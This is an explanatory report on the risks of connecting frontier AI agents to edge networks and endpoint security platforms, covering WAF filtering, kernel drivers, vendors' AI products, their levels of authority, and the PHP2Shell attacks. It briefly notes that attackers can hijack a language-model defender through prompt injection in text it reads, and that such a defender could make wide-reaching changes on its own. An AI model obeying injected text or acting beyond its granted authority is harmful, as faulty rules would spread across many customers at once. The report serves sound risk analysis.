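# Risks of placing autonomous AI defenders at internet chokepoints

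## Where edge networks and endpoint agents sit, and what an AI defender is

A small number of companies run much of the world's computer security. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly operate edge networks, worldwide sets of servers that receive visitors' requests to a website before the website does. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and their rivals sell endpoint agents, security programs that run on individual computers and are controlled from the vendor's servers. Both are chokepoints because one company controls a system that carries the traffic or software updates of very many other organisations. In 2026 some of these companies began to connect frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, to their systems. The models look for attacks, write protections and deploy them with varying amounts of human approval. An AI agent in this role is an AI defender.

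AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a working attack on it, and many owners of websites and computers have nobody who could respond that quickly. A defender at a chokepoint can protect all of them at once. That reach also creates three risks: a single faulty change could fail everywhere at the same time, an attacker could take over the defender and use its powers, or the AI could act wrongly on its own.

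### A web request on its way to a small shop

A shop might sell candles through a website on one rented server. To sign up with an edge network, its owner changes the shop's entry in the domain name system, the internet's address book, so that the shop's domain name leads to the edge network. When a customer types in that name, the browser connects to one of the edge network's servers, usually one nearby.

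The browser encrypts this connection only as far as the edge server, which the shop does not own. The edge network holds a certificate for the shop's name, so it can complete the TLS handshake (the exchange in which two computers agree on encryption keys) in the shop's place. It then decrypts everything the customer sends, including passwords and form entries, because its filter cannot inspect encrypted content. To pass the request on, the edge network opens a second connection to the shop's own server. Fastly's *Edge processing phases model*, a technical description of one such network, places the security inspection before this second connection, which has its own TLS handshake if the shop's server uses encryption.

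The filtering happens there, and Cloudflare publishes the order of its steps. It first converts the web address to a standard form, since attackers can spell the same address in several ways to slip past a rule. It then applies custom rules, which the site's owner writes, and rate limits, which cap how many requests a visitor may send. Next come managed rules, which Cloudflare writes for its customers in general, and a check for bots. The request later reaches the settings for the cache, the store of saved pages from which the edge network can answer without contacting the shop. Any of the filters can stop the request before it reaches the shop. The shop's reply travels back through the same network, which can inspect it too, for instance for confidential data.

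The custom and managed rules belong to the web application firewall (WAF), a filter that inspects web requests and blocks those that match rules or score as attacks. A signature is a rule that describes a known attack, such as a fragment of database code in a search box where a customer would type "beeswax". According to Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026), the company also runs a trained model on every request and assigns a WAF Attack Score from 1 to 99, where a low number means a close resemblance to past attacks. The score can catch variations on known attacks that no signature describes yet, but it is an estimate, so someone has to choose a cut-off for blocking. If the shop blocks only scores under 5, some attacks will get through, but if it blocks everything under 50, it will turn away some customers.

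A WAF can also help protect software that has a known flaw until it is fixed. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the shop's checkout software. To fix it, the owner has to install an update from the software's maker, but may not hear about the update for weeks. Meanwhile, the edge network can add a rule, called a virtual patch, that blocks requests that would exploit the flaw. The flaw remains in the software, so an attacker who finds the server's own address and connects to it directly, bypassing the edge network, may still be able to exploit it.

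Cloudflare reports that a new detection reaches its entire network in under 30 seconds, but its traditional target for getting from the first public demonstration of an attack to a live rule has been 12 hours. The company now considers this too slow, because frontier models can find flaws and build working attacks in a fraction of the time people needed. Nearly all of the delay comes from noticing the attack, then writing and checking the rule. The main practical reason for putting an AI at this point in the network is that it can speed up this work, which still depends on people.

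Filters also break, so their designers have to decide in advance what happens to traffic when they do. A filter that fails open lets all traffic through, so the candle shop keeps trading without protection. If it fails closed, it stops all traffic, blocking both attackers and legitimate users. The shop would probably prefer its filter to fail open, while a hospital would probably want the one protecting its patient database to fail closed. This choice makes no difference if the edge servers themselves stop working. The shop's name still points to them, so requests have nowhere else to go and traffic stops, as if the filter had failed closed.

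### A detection on a laptop

The shop's accountant opens an email attachment, which starts a script in the background that tries to download a program. This traffic doesn't pass through a WAF, so only the endpoint agent on the accountant's laptop could stop the script.

CrowdStrike's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for the year to January 2026 describes how the company's endpoint agent, the Falcon sensor, handles such a case. The sensor records events, such as a program starting or a file appearing, and compares them with a local picture of activity on the machine. It can respond immediately, either automatically or on a person's command, even when the laptop is offline. When there is a connection, the sensor also streams the events to CrowdStrike's cloud, where software correlates them with trillions of events a week from other customers. A script that looks merely odd on one laptop is much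 more suspicious if it also appeared at thirty other firms that morning. The cloud can then reconfigure the sensor in real time to monitor different events or take different actions. This makes the endpoint agent a chokepoint, because the vendor can change what a program on the accountant's laptop does without the accountant doing anything.

How much damage a bad change can do depends on whether the program runs in the operating system's core, the kernel. Operating systems keep ordinary programs separate from it. A browser or word processor runs in user mode, and if it crashes, Windows can restart it without a reboot. Kernel-mode code runs with the system's full trust. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security vendors, including Microsoft, want to run code in the kernel. A kernel driver can see activity across the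 whole machine and block a file or program before it runs. It can load early in startup, before malware that tries to hide there, and it may handle heavy network traffic faster. It is also hard to disable, even for an intruder with administrator rights. This matters because disabling security software is an obvious early step in an attack.

Running in the kernel makes an endpoint agent less resilient. Kernel code, as Microsoft puts it, "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", so a bug in a driver can bring down the whole computer. If the driver loads at every startup, the computer may crash again each time, before it can fetch a corrected file. This makes it hard to guarantee that the agent will fail open. CrowdStrike had designed the part of its sensor that reads detection files to cope with bad content, but in July 2024 a bad file still crashed Windows.

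Microsoft's *What's next* announced that the Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on 17 November 2026. The platform lets a security product run in user mode, outside the kernel, and still monitor and block events in the file system, running processes and the Windows registry. Sophos and Bitdefender planned their first products on it for the end of 2026 and CrowdStrike for the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft also planned to preview a version of its own Defender. Security products will not all leave the kernel soon. CrowdStrike's technology chief described the platform as a way to "augment" the kernel-level protection its customers already have, which suggests that CrowdStrike will keep its driver.

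Detection files reach a laptop by a faster route than the sensor, the program that reads them. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes both routes. New versions of the sensor went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content skipped most of this. These files contain no program code, only settings that determine which behaviour the sensor's existing code looks for. Software in the cloud checked each file before it went out to the sensors. The reasoning was that new attack techniques appear too often to wait for a software release, and that settings are safer than code. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because settings change what the code does with the machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file of 19 July 2024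 after 78 minutes, but computers around the world had already loaded it. In the same review, the company promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over when they arrive.

### How concentrated the chokepoints are

Cloudflare says it sees "roughly a fifth of the web". It does not say whether that means websites, requests or data volume, which can differ considerably, so the figure is best treated as an order of magnitude. By any of these measures, one company's managed rules filter traffic to a very large number of unrelated organisations.

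Public figures for endpoint agents mostly measure sales, which are a poor guide to how many machines run each product. The research firm Gartner estimates that CrowdStrike and Microsoft together hold 40% of the market, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Gartner names 6 ‘leaders’ in $18bn endpoint protection market. Who are they?* (2026). A rival firm, IDC, put Microsoft alone at 28.6% for 2024, up from 25.8% a year earlier, according to Microsoft. These estimates come from different firms and different years, so subtracting one from the other would not give CrowdStrike's share. Sales also understate Microsoft's reach, since Windows comes with Defender Antivirus switched on. About 8.5 million Windows computers running CrowdStrike's sensor crashed in July 2024, which gives a minimum for the number of machines that had it installed.

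IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) describes the market as fragmented, with no single vendor dominant. Market share is a reasonable measure of competition, but the risk of a large failure depends on how many machines one update can reach and who relies on them. A vendor that is far from a monopoly can therefore still pose a very large risk. CrowdStrike, for example, reports that 25 of the 50 US states have standardised on its platform.

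One vendor may also come to control both kinds of chokepoint, the program on the accountant's laptop and the connection the laptop uses. On 23 November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. Zscaler's network sits between companies' staff and the services they connect to, and it processes more than 750 billion transactions a day. The companies expect to close the deal between August 2027 and January 2028.

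### What counts as an AI defender

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step, carries it out with software tools, looks at the result and continues until the task is done. An AI defender is such an agent at a chokepoint, with four abilities:

- It reads material such as traffic logs, alerts, suspicious files and published reports of new flaws.
- It decides whether something is an attack and how serious it is.
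- It proposes a change to the defences, for example a new WAF rule or an order to cut the accountant's laptop off from the network.
- It acts, by putting the change into force.

Products differ most in how much the agent can change without human approval. Some vendors require a person to approve every change, and others let the agent make certain changes alone.

Automatic blocking predates AI defenders. Signatures and low Attack Scores both block requests without human approval. An AI defender differs in its range of possible outputs. A signature gives a match or no match, and the Attack Score gives a number from 1 to 99. Either can be wrong about millions of requests, but neither can write a new rule, change a setting or run a command. Engineers can replay recorded traffic through a classifier and count its mistakes. They can't test an AI defender as thoroughly, because it may produce any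 rule or script that its tools accept, far more than any set of test cases could cover.

The Attack Score model runs on every request, so it has to be small and very fast. A frontier model is too slow and expensive for that, so it works outside the traffic path, using logs and alerts to change the filters that traffic then meets. A classifier's mistake affects one request at a time, although it may repeat the mistake often, but a mistaken rule from an AI defender applies to every later request that matches it, on every site that uses the rule. All of these systems take in text that attackers wrote, but only a language model can mistake some of that text for instructions, which attackers exploit through prompt injection.

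Vendors call all of this "AI", which makes their claims hard to compare. The machine-learning models inside CrowdStrike's sensor are classifiers, not AI defenders in the sense used here. Many products that include a language model don't meet the definition either. In June 2026, IT Channel Oxygen reported Gartner's view that generative AI features in endpoint products mainly did administrative work, such as summarising incidents, and that few security teams had adopted them. CrowdStrike, however, says its Charlotte AI system makes security decisions autonomously when it sorts through detections, within limits that each customer sets.

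## What AI defenders are now allowed to change

The same model can be harmless in one product and powerful in another, because the software around it might show its output to an analyst or turn it into a command that cuts a laptop off from the network. The defenders that vendors released or announced in 2026 can have four levels of authority. Some only advise, explaining an alert or ranking risks while people decide how to respond. Others draft a rule or command that takes effect only if a person approves it. A defender that acts within fixed limits changes live systems without asking, but only in ways that people defined in advance. A defender that acts freely would choose both the action and how far it reaches.

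Nearly all the evidence about these products comes from the companies that sell them, which often claim more autonomy for the products in press releases than in technical posts. Where the two conflict, the technical post is usually more reliable because it describes the steps between the model and the live system.

### The OpenAI models behind Cloudflare's and CrowdStrike's services

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for supplying AI models to people who defend software. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) set out the programme's aim of speeding up the patching of flaws as well as their discovery. On 10 August the company introduced two access tiers, described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Those filters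 also block legitimate work, since a person testing a flaw and a person exploiting it may ask for the same code. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for security, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training in finding unknown flaws and building working attacks on them.

That training also made the model refuse far less often. OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the usual filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, so removing the filters made almost no difference. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. However, it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes shorter and less detailed reports. This could matter in a product where people have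 to review what the model proposes.

OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors their accounts and restricts what they may use the models for. It also advises users to run security work in isolated environments, without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. Within those conditions, a security vendor using the models decides what their output may change on its customers' systems.

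Cloudflare accesses GPT-5.6-Cyber through the Daybreak Defense Network, which OpenAI uses to supply Daybreak models for other companies' security services. CrowdStrike uses the same model under a partnership with OpenAI that the two companies expanded on 2 September. A weakness in the model could therefore affect both Cloudflare's edge network and CrowdStrike's endpoint agents.

Neither company depends entirely on OpenAI. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains that the company built its scanning software to work with any model. CrowdStrike lets customers build agents on a model of their choice. GPT-5.6-Cyber also wasn't OpenAI's most capable model in September. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as "High" but not "Critical". According to The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout*, OpenAI said that same week that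 another model, Astra, had reached the critical threshold, but CrowdStrike's announcements did not include it.

### Cloudflare's service for finding and blocking flaws

Cloudflare opened early access to Vulnerability Discovery and Remediation on 3 September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare taps OpenAI’s cyber models to find and block code flaws* (2026). The service searches a customer's source code for flaws and proposes ways to fix or block them. Ordinary scanners may report thousands of flaws without showing which ones attackers can reach. Because Cloudflare carries the customer's traffic, it can see whether visitors use the flawed code and whether anyone is probing it.

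*Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, by Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues, describes how Cloudflare uses agents to look for flaws in an application's code. Cloudflare first takes a snapshot of traffic and security events that shows which of the application's routes are active. A route is an address pattern, such as the one for a shop's checkout page, that leads to a particular piece of code. A reconnaissance agent maps these routes to the code behind them and sends hunter agents into specific sections. The hunters can use the traffic data to focus on busy or recently attacked routes, but they must find evidence of the flaw in the code itself. A validation stage then checks the proposed fixes and rates each flaw based on the code, though heavy traffic or signs of probing can raise the rating.

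The customer receives a ranked list of flaws with a code patch for each. Where the evidence supports it, the list also includes a custom WAF rule as a virtual patch while the customer's developers review the code. Each rule matches the method (whether a request asks to read, change or delete something), the path and any other details that a request needs to reach the flawed code. The service proposes no rule if a route's pattern consists only of variables and wildcards, because such a pattern could match almost any address.

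GPT-5.6-Cyber takes part in the reconnaissance, hunting and validation, but it runs on OpenAI's servers. Cloudflare runs the harness, the software that connects the model to data and tools. The harness removes material the investigation doesn't need before sending data to OpenAI, and it checks every tool call against the investigation's access policy. Sanderson and colleagues state that the model "cannot apply any patch or rule it proposes".

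Software outside the model tests each proposal, and Cloudflare's staff validate it before the customer sees it. For a WAF rule, the tests check the syntax and run the rule against invented requests that represent expected traffic. This protects real visitors during the test, but a rule could pass and still block legitimate requests, because the invented ones may not include unusual requests from an old browser or a payment company's server.

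Cloudflare's statements are not quite consistent on whether customers approve each change. Sanderson and colleagues write that customers review every result before deciding whether to deploy a change, but also that Cloudflare will deploy the rules if a customer has authorised the service to defend its zone (a domain and its settings). Cloudflare's press release (2026) went further, promising that organisations could "automatically block attacks at the edge". These statements are compatible if Cloudflare can deploy rules without asking each time once a customer has given permission for a whole zone. Cloudflare's staff would presumably still validate each rule, and the customer would still decide on each code patch.

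The candle shop could not sign up for any of this because it is open only to selected enterprise customers. According to *Cloudflare and CrowdStrike Bring AI Agents Into the Cyber Defense Fight* (Mboizi, 2026), which describes this limit, each customer starts with a single application.

### AI agents that sort alerts for Cloudflare's analysts

The vulnerability service is part of Managed Defense, in which Cloudflare's staff monitor customers' systems day and night. Cloudflare (2026) promises in a customer brief that staff will review each alert within 30 minutes. During an attack, they analyse the traffic and put protections in place "with your approval".

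*Building an evidence-grounded agentic security operations harness on Cloudflare* (Cloudflare, October 2026) describes a team of specialised AI agents that analyse these alerts. Ordinary code collects the evidence by a fixed procedure that the models do not control, so the same alert should lead to the same records. The models then interpret those records and send recommendations to a human analyst. They can still misread a log entry, but the analyst can compare each recommendation with the records behind it.

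If the promise in the brief still holds, a Cloudflare analyst and the customer must both agree to a change. The agents can shorten the analysis, but reading it and deciding still takes both people far longer than the network takes to distribute the finished rule.

Cloudflare also offers a chat assistant called Cloudy, which has less influence over the defences. According to Cloudflare, a user can ask it about a suspicious internet address and follow the links to related attacks. The user then decides whether to block anything.

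Cloudflare's *Adaptive application security for the AI era* (2026) presents a framework for more automated security that includes "AI-powered response in a continuous learning loop". It describes a direction for several products and does not establish that a language model is already allowed to change rules by itself.

### A bot detector that retrains itself

The clearest example of a Cloudflare system that acts without approval is a classifier that gives every request a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or an automated program sent it. Website owners use the score in their rules, for instance to show a puzzle to visitors who are probably bots. The model behind the score used to change only when Cloudflare released a new version, while attackers could adapt within days. Cloudflare's documentation lists version 3 in the second quarter of 2020 and version 4 in the first quarter of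 2021.

Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* describes a replacement that retrains continuously on live traffic. It uses signals such as how a program sets up its encrypted connection, how the program behaves over a whole session and whether it passes Cloudflare's tests for human visitors. Each new version first runs in shadow mode, scoring real requests alongside the current version without affecting visitors. If it would score real people worse, it doesn't go live. Otherwise, its weights, the numbers that determine its scores, spread across the network automatically. Enterprise customers choose once whether to accept automatic updates and do not approve each version.

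Like the Attack Score, the bot score almost certainly does not come from a frontier model. Cloudflare analyses more than a trillion requests a day, or about 12 million a second, for signs of automated abuse. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported that Cloudflare's bot detector used decision trees in 2020, a much simpler kind of model, and took about 50 microseconds per request. Pope does not specify the current design, but it has to meet similar demands. A faulty version of the detector could make many websites turn away real customers.

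Cloudflare plans to let the system write its own detection rules, a broader power. Software would search recent traffic for suspicious combinations of signals, such as a program that identifies itself as one browser but connects like another. It would turn the best combinations into "disposable rules" and switch them on and off at random intervals, so attackers could not easily learn what had blocked them. Pope writes that this feature and the ability to learn from customers' corrections are "soon to follow".

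Pope identifies continuous retraining as the only one of three components that launched. Cloudflare's (2026) press release is less specific and gives a different impression. It introduces an engine that "continuously rewrites its own defenses", and Cloudflare's longer version of the text presents the short-lived rules as part of what customers are getting.

Automatic changes of this kind predate the current products. Pope notes that Cloudflare has for years used a similar system against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic. The system finds a pattern in the attack, sends protection across the network and adjusts that protection as the traffic changes.

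### CrowdStrike's assessments and autonomous workflows

At its conference in Las Vegas, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it would bring GPT-5.6-Cyber to Falcon, its security platform. The model is starting in just one service, Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience, which assesses a customer's exposure to attack. CrowdStrike runs the model in its own harness to analyse the paths an attacker could take and help set priorities for repairs, and human experts oversee the work. The service gives the customer advice and sends no commands to laptops. CrowdStrike plans to use the model more widely across Falcon, where OpenAI's models were already in use by April, according to the company's *Frontier AI for Defenders* (2026).

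The harness may matter as much as the choice of model. The Next Web cites tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen, which set 18 models to attack a live network. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 on its own and came fifteenth. With an attack harness, the firm says, it rivalled the leader with a score of 80. The Next Web says nobody has published a test of the same approach in defence.

CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI has more authority than its assessment service. In a separate release, CrowdStrike (2026) describes agents that investigate an incident together, each covering one area such as computers, user accounts or cloud services. They weigh the evidence, agree on an explanation and give an analyst a verdict with "staged response actions", which are ready for the analyst to launch. Customers set the level of autonomy for each workflow, from human approval to "fully autonomous execution".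 If the shop used a fully autonomous workflow, Charlotte AI could cut off the accountant's laptop in the middle of the night without anyone's approval.

"Fully autonomous" here probably means autonomous within a workflow the customer has built, so the customer still decides which actions are possible. The release also warns that some features it discusses are still in development but doesn't identify them, and it gives no figures for how many customers have removed the approval step. The evidence is better for Charlotte AI's more limited power to sort detections by itself.

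CrowdStrike describes a memory shared "across every agent, investigation, and tenant". A tenant is normally one customer's separate account. If this memory connects unrelated customers, a mistaken conclusion at one company could influence investigations at others. CrowdStrike does not explain in the release how it separates customers' data.

CrowdStrike is also developing SafeMind, a family of models based on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. One model, Red Tempest, looks for ways to attack a system, and another, Blue Solano, tries to close them. The harness sets them against each other repeatedly so that both improve. When it introduced SafeMind on 1 September, CrowdStrike (2026) claimed that its harnesses "can autonomously act on risk", but it described how SafeMind would operate inside Falcon in the future tense.

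The company reports a 29% higher detection rate than other leading models and a sixfold increase in repair speed. It does not name those models or describe the tests, so the figures are weak evidence of how SafeMind would perform on customers' computers. In *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*, Montenegro (2026) considers the decision to build specialised models defensible but thinks autonomous defence still has to mature.

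CrowdStrike has a separate product, Falcon Guardian, for controlling other companies' AI agents. It monitors OpenAI's Codex coding agents on customers' systems and enforces the limits each customer sets on what the agents may do.

### Other vendors of endpoint security

Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (November 2026) describes an architecture for "governed, agentic defense" that customers can build with the company's security products and its Azure cloud. Each customer would decide which actions its agents may take and who approves them. The design is evidence that Microsoft expects customers to want such systems, but it doesn't show that Defender already acts this way.

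LimaCharlie, a smaller company that provides a platform for security operations, makes the boldest claim about present use. *Composable AI Agents and the SOC That Runs Itself*, its article on the aggregator site SecuritySenses, describes agents that investigate alerts, isolate compromised computers and write their own detection rules before the human analysts arrive for the day. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles a company's alerts.) The company says this already happens on its platform.

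LimaCharlie's claim is plausible, since isolating a computer and adding a rule are routine commands on such platforms. But it is a marketing claim and includes no figures for how often the agents act or are wrong.

### Which levels of authority are in use

Some AI defenders in use today only advise or draft changes. Cloudflare's frontier-model services do no more than this unless a customer has given permission for a whole zone. Other defenders can act within fixed limits. Cloudflare's classifier is the best-documented example, and CrowdStrike and LimaCharlie say that language-model agents now do this too. None of these vendors documents a defender that acts freely. CrowdStrike's marketing for SafeMind comes closest to describing one, but the company has not specified what limits would apply to it.

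| Authority | Product | What can reach live systems | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Cloudflare's Cloudy | Nothing without a user's action | In use |
| Advises | CrowdStrike's assessment service with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Nothing directly; experts help customers set priorities | Announced September 2026 |
| Advises | Cloudflare's Managed Defense agents | Protections that an analyst puts in place with the customer's approval | In use |
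| Drafts for approval | Cloudflare's Vulnerability Discovery and Remediation | Code patches and WAF rules that the customer approves; rules also under permission for a whole zone | Early access by invitation |
| Drafts for approval | Charlotte AI with an analyst | Response actions that the analyst launches | Announced; some features may be unreleased |
| Acts within fixed limits | Cloudflare's Adaptive Intelligence, retraining | New bot scores from a classifier, without approval of each version | In use |
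| Acts within fixed limits | Charlotte AI, sorting detections | Decisions about detections, within the customer's limits | In use, by CrowdStrike's account |
| Acts within fixed limits | LimaCharlie's agents | Isolation of computers and new detection rules | In use, by LimaCharlie's account |
| Acts within fixed limits | Charlotte AI in autonomous workflows | Any action that the customer's workflow contains | Announced; availability unclear |
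| Acts within fixed limits | Cloudflare's Adaptive Intelligence, disposable rules | Short-lived detection rules | Promised |
| Acts freely | No documented product | Actions and scope of the AI's own choosing | SafeMind promises autonomous action, with unspecified limits |

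## Protection for owners who cannot patch in time

The candle shop can't sign up for most of these AI services, and its owner wouldn't have time to supervise them. It does get managed rules from its edge network. When attackers start using a new flaw, those rules may be the shop's only protection for days, because nobody there follows security news.

Many other owners are in a similar position. A clinic might have a booking page built by a contractor who has moved away. A small water utility might run its customer portal on a server that its technicians are afraid to restart. A sports club's site might have no maintainer and stay online only because a former treasurer's card still pays for the hosting. Most of these owners could probably install an update if someone showed them how, but they would first have to learn that they need it.

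Owners have a growing number of software flaws to learn about. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 new flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number exploited has doubled too, to roughly 1,400, or about four a day. Owners can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

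Attackers also leave less time to respond. Companies often give themselves seven or 30 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems. After attacks on the programming language PHP in October 2026, Amazon argued that attackers no longer wait that long and that companies should set deadlines in hours (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*). Hardly any small owners can patch within hours.

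### PHP2Shell, hour by hour

PHP runs on the server and builds the pages of many websites, including WordPress sites. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Adam Engst of the newsletter TidBITS, who estimates that 70% of websites run on PHP. The two flaws known as PHP2Shell were in the language itself, and either could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains both flaws. PHP limits how much memory each request may use. With the first flaw, if a request reached that limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. On servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server through the mod_php module, an attacker could trigger this before any of the site's own code ran. With the second flaw, a fatal error left PHP pointing to memory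 from an earlier request, which a later request could misuse. Careful site programming would not have prevented the first attack on those servers, and updating a WordPress plug-in would not have fixed either flaw.

PHP's own developers had struggled to fix the memory problem quickly. One of them noticed its first signs in 2024, while fixing an issue from an outside audit. The security team drafted several solutions, but each risked breaking existing software, creating new ways to crash a server or forcing changes to many extensions written by other people. The team decided by consensus and knew of no way to exploit the problem, so the work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. Fixing it then took ten weeks, and the developers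 planned to publish on 22 October.

The details leaked first. In UTC, the sequence was:

- 17 October: The earliest known attempt reached Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. According to Riley, it came through a commercial anonymisation network.
- 20 October, about 15:00: The identification numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online, by the PHP Foundation's account.
- 21 October, 03:02: Cloudflare activated default WAF rules for affected customers after seeing traffic aimed at the flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026).
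- 21 October, 13:40: PHP's developers released the fixes. The time comes from a statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency, which EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) cites. The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026) gives the scheduled time as 14:00.
- 21 October, within 45 minutes of the announcement: Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts, up from thousands in the ten hours before it.
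- 21 October, within two hours: The count reached hundreds of thousands. It was in the millions when Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted these figures late that day, Riley reports.

Cloudflare's rules were live more than ten and a half hours before the fixes. In that period, even an expert owner had no official update to install. Some owners changed PHP's settings to make an attack harder, though a PHP core developer warned that updating was the only real remedy. Others shut down their sites, and Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

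The head start was probably the smaller part of the benefit. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks before the fixes and millions afterwards, so nearly all the attempts came when a fix existed but many owners had not installed it. For the candle shop, the important period runs from 03:02 on 21 October until someone updates its server, which could be weeks later or never.

Even attentive owners struggled to update. They spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages. Owners running PHP 8.1 or older had a bigger problem, because the PHP project no longer publishes standard updates for those versions. They had to get a fix from another supplier or move to a newer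 version, which can break an old site. Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions.

Owners who installed the October update were still at risk. Two days after its release, another critical PHP flaw became public, this time in the feature that tracks upload progress. The update expected to fix it came only on 19 November, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. Owners therefore spent almost four weeks with a publicly known flaw and no official fix. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of the seven critical flaws patched that day was an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell itself, so owners who had updated in October had to update again.

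### Attempts, working exploits and break-ins

Amazon reported an attack on 17 October, but PHP's security team said at the release that it had not seen a working exploit in use outside testing. Both statements can be true. Amazon recorded an attempt against a decoy, and Riley notes that nobody knows whether the early attempts would have worked on a real system. An attacker with only a rough idea of the flaw could have sent requests that looked right but did nothing. The PHP team was also describing only what it had seen, and a small group of developers is unlikely to have seen much of the world's attack traffic.

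At least one person outside the trusted circle most likely knew something about the flaws by 17 October. Amazon suspects that several people did by the eve of the release, because the attempts varied. This does not establish that anyone broke in before the fixes. Cloudflare's rules arrived before public disclosure, but more than three days after the first known attempt.

The situation stayed unclear for another week. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab's sensors had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Most of those addresses were only probing, but 171 were sending code. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had captured 35 successful attacks on honeypots running an unpatched version of PHP. He had made them easy to attack by having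 a single worker process handle all requests, so his result proves that the exploit could work but not that it worked reliably elsewhere. The security firm Trail of Bits had built a much more reliable exploit and kept it private.

Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries, and that one breach involved a network linked to the US government.

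A low number of break-ins could mean that the WAF rules stopped the attacks, that owners patched quickly, or that the exploit was hard to get working. The difficulty of the exploit probably explains much of the low number in the first week. The rules may have helped more later, as attackers improved their tools and the slowest owners still had not patched.

### Rules that are on by default

Owners who don't install updates are also unlikely to open a WAF settings page, so a virtual patch will probably protect them only if it is on by default.

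Two related WordPress flaws from July 2026, known as wp2shell, show how well this protection can work. One let an attacker alter a site's database queries, and the other let an attacker run code without logging in. The second worked only on sites without a persistent object cache, a store of database results that busy sites often add and small ones often lack. WordPress's security team told Cloudflare about the flaws in advance. *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities* (Molteni, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that went live at 17:03 UTC on 17 July and blocked matching requests from the start.

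Customers on free plans got these rules automatically. Customers on paid plans had to make sure managed rules were enabled and that they had not earlier set the WAF to log matches instead of blocking them. The candle shop on a free plan was therefore safer by default than a paying company that had misconfigured its rules.

WordPress also forced the update onto affected sites, which was better still because it removed the flaw. PHP's developers have no similar way to update most servers, because PHP usually comes through a hosting company or an operating system. This is one reason filtering was more important in October than in July.

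On 20 November, Cloudflare used the same approach to block attacks using ruby2shell, a flaw that let attackers corrupt memory in websites built with Rails or Sinatra, two frameworks for the programming language Ruby. The block protected all customers, including those on free plans (Cloudflare, 2026).

Two days earlier the company had been more cautious. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists six rules for a flaw called Java4Shell, all of which Cloudflare released in log mode because they might block legitimate requests. The attack involved malformed text in Base64, a common data encoding, and harmless programs produce such text too. In log mode the WAF records a match and lets the request through. This helps a company whose analysts read the log and decide whether to block, but it doesn't protect the sports club. According to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework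 adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026), the company also shipped a disabled rule for a flaw that let visitors skip some access checks in Next.js, a framework for building websites.

Other vendors make similar choices. BitNinja, which sells security software for web servers, released three wp2shell rules that were on in its "Medium" and "High" settings. Users of its "Recommended" setting had to turn them on by hand until the company added them there (Angyalos, 2026). Until then, customers who followed the vendor's recommendation had less protection by default than those who chose a stricter setting.

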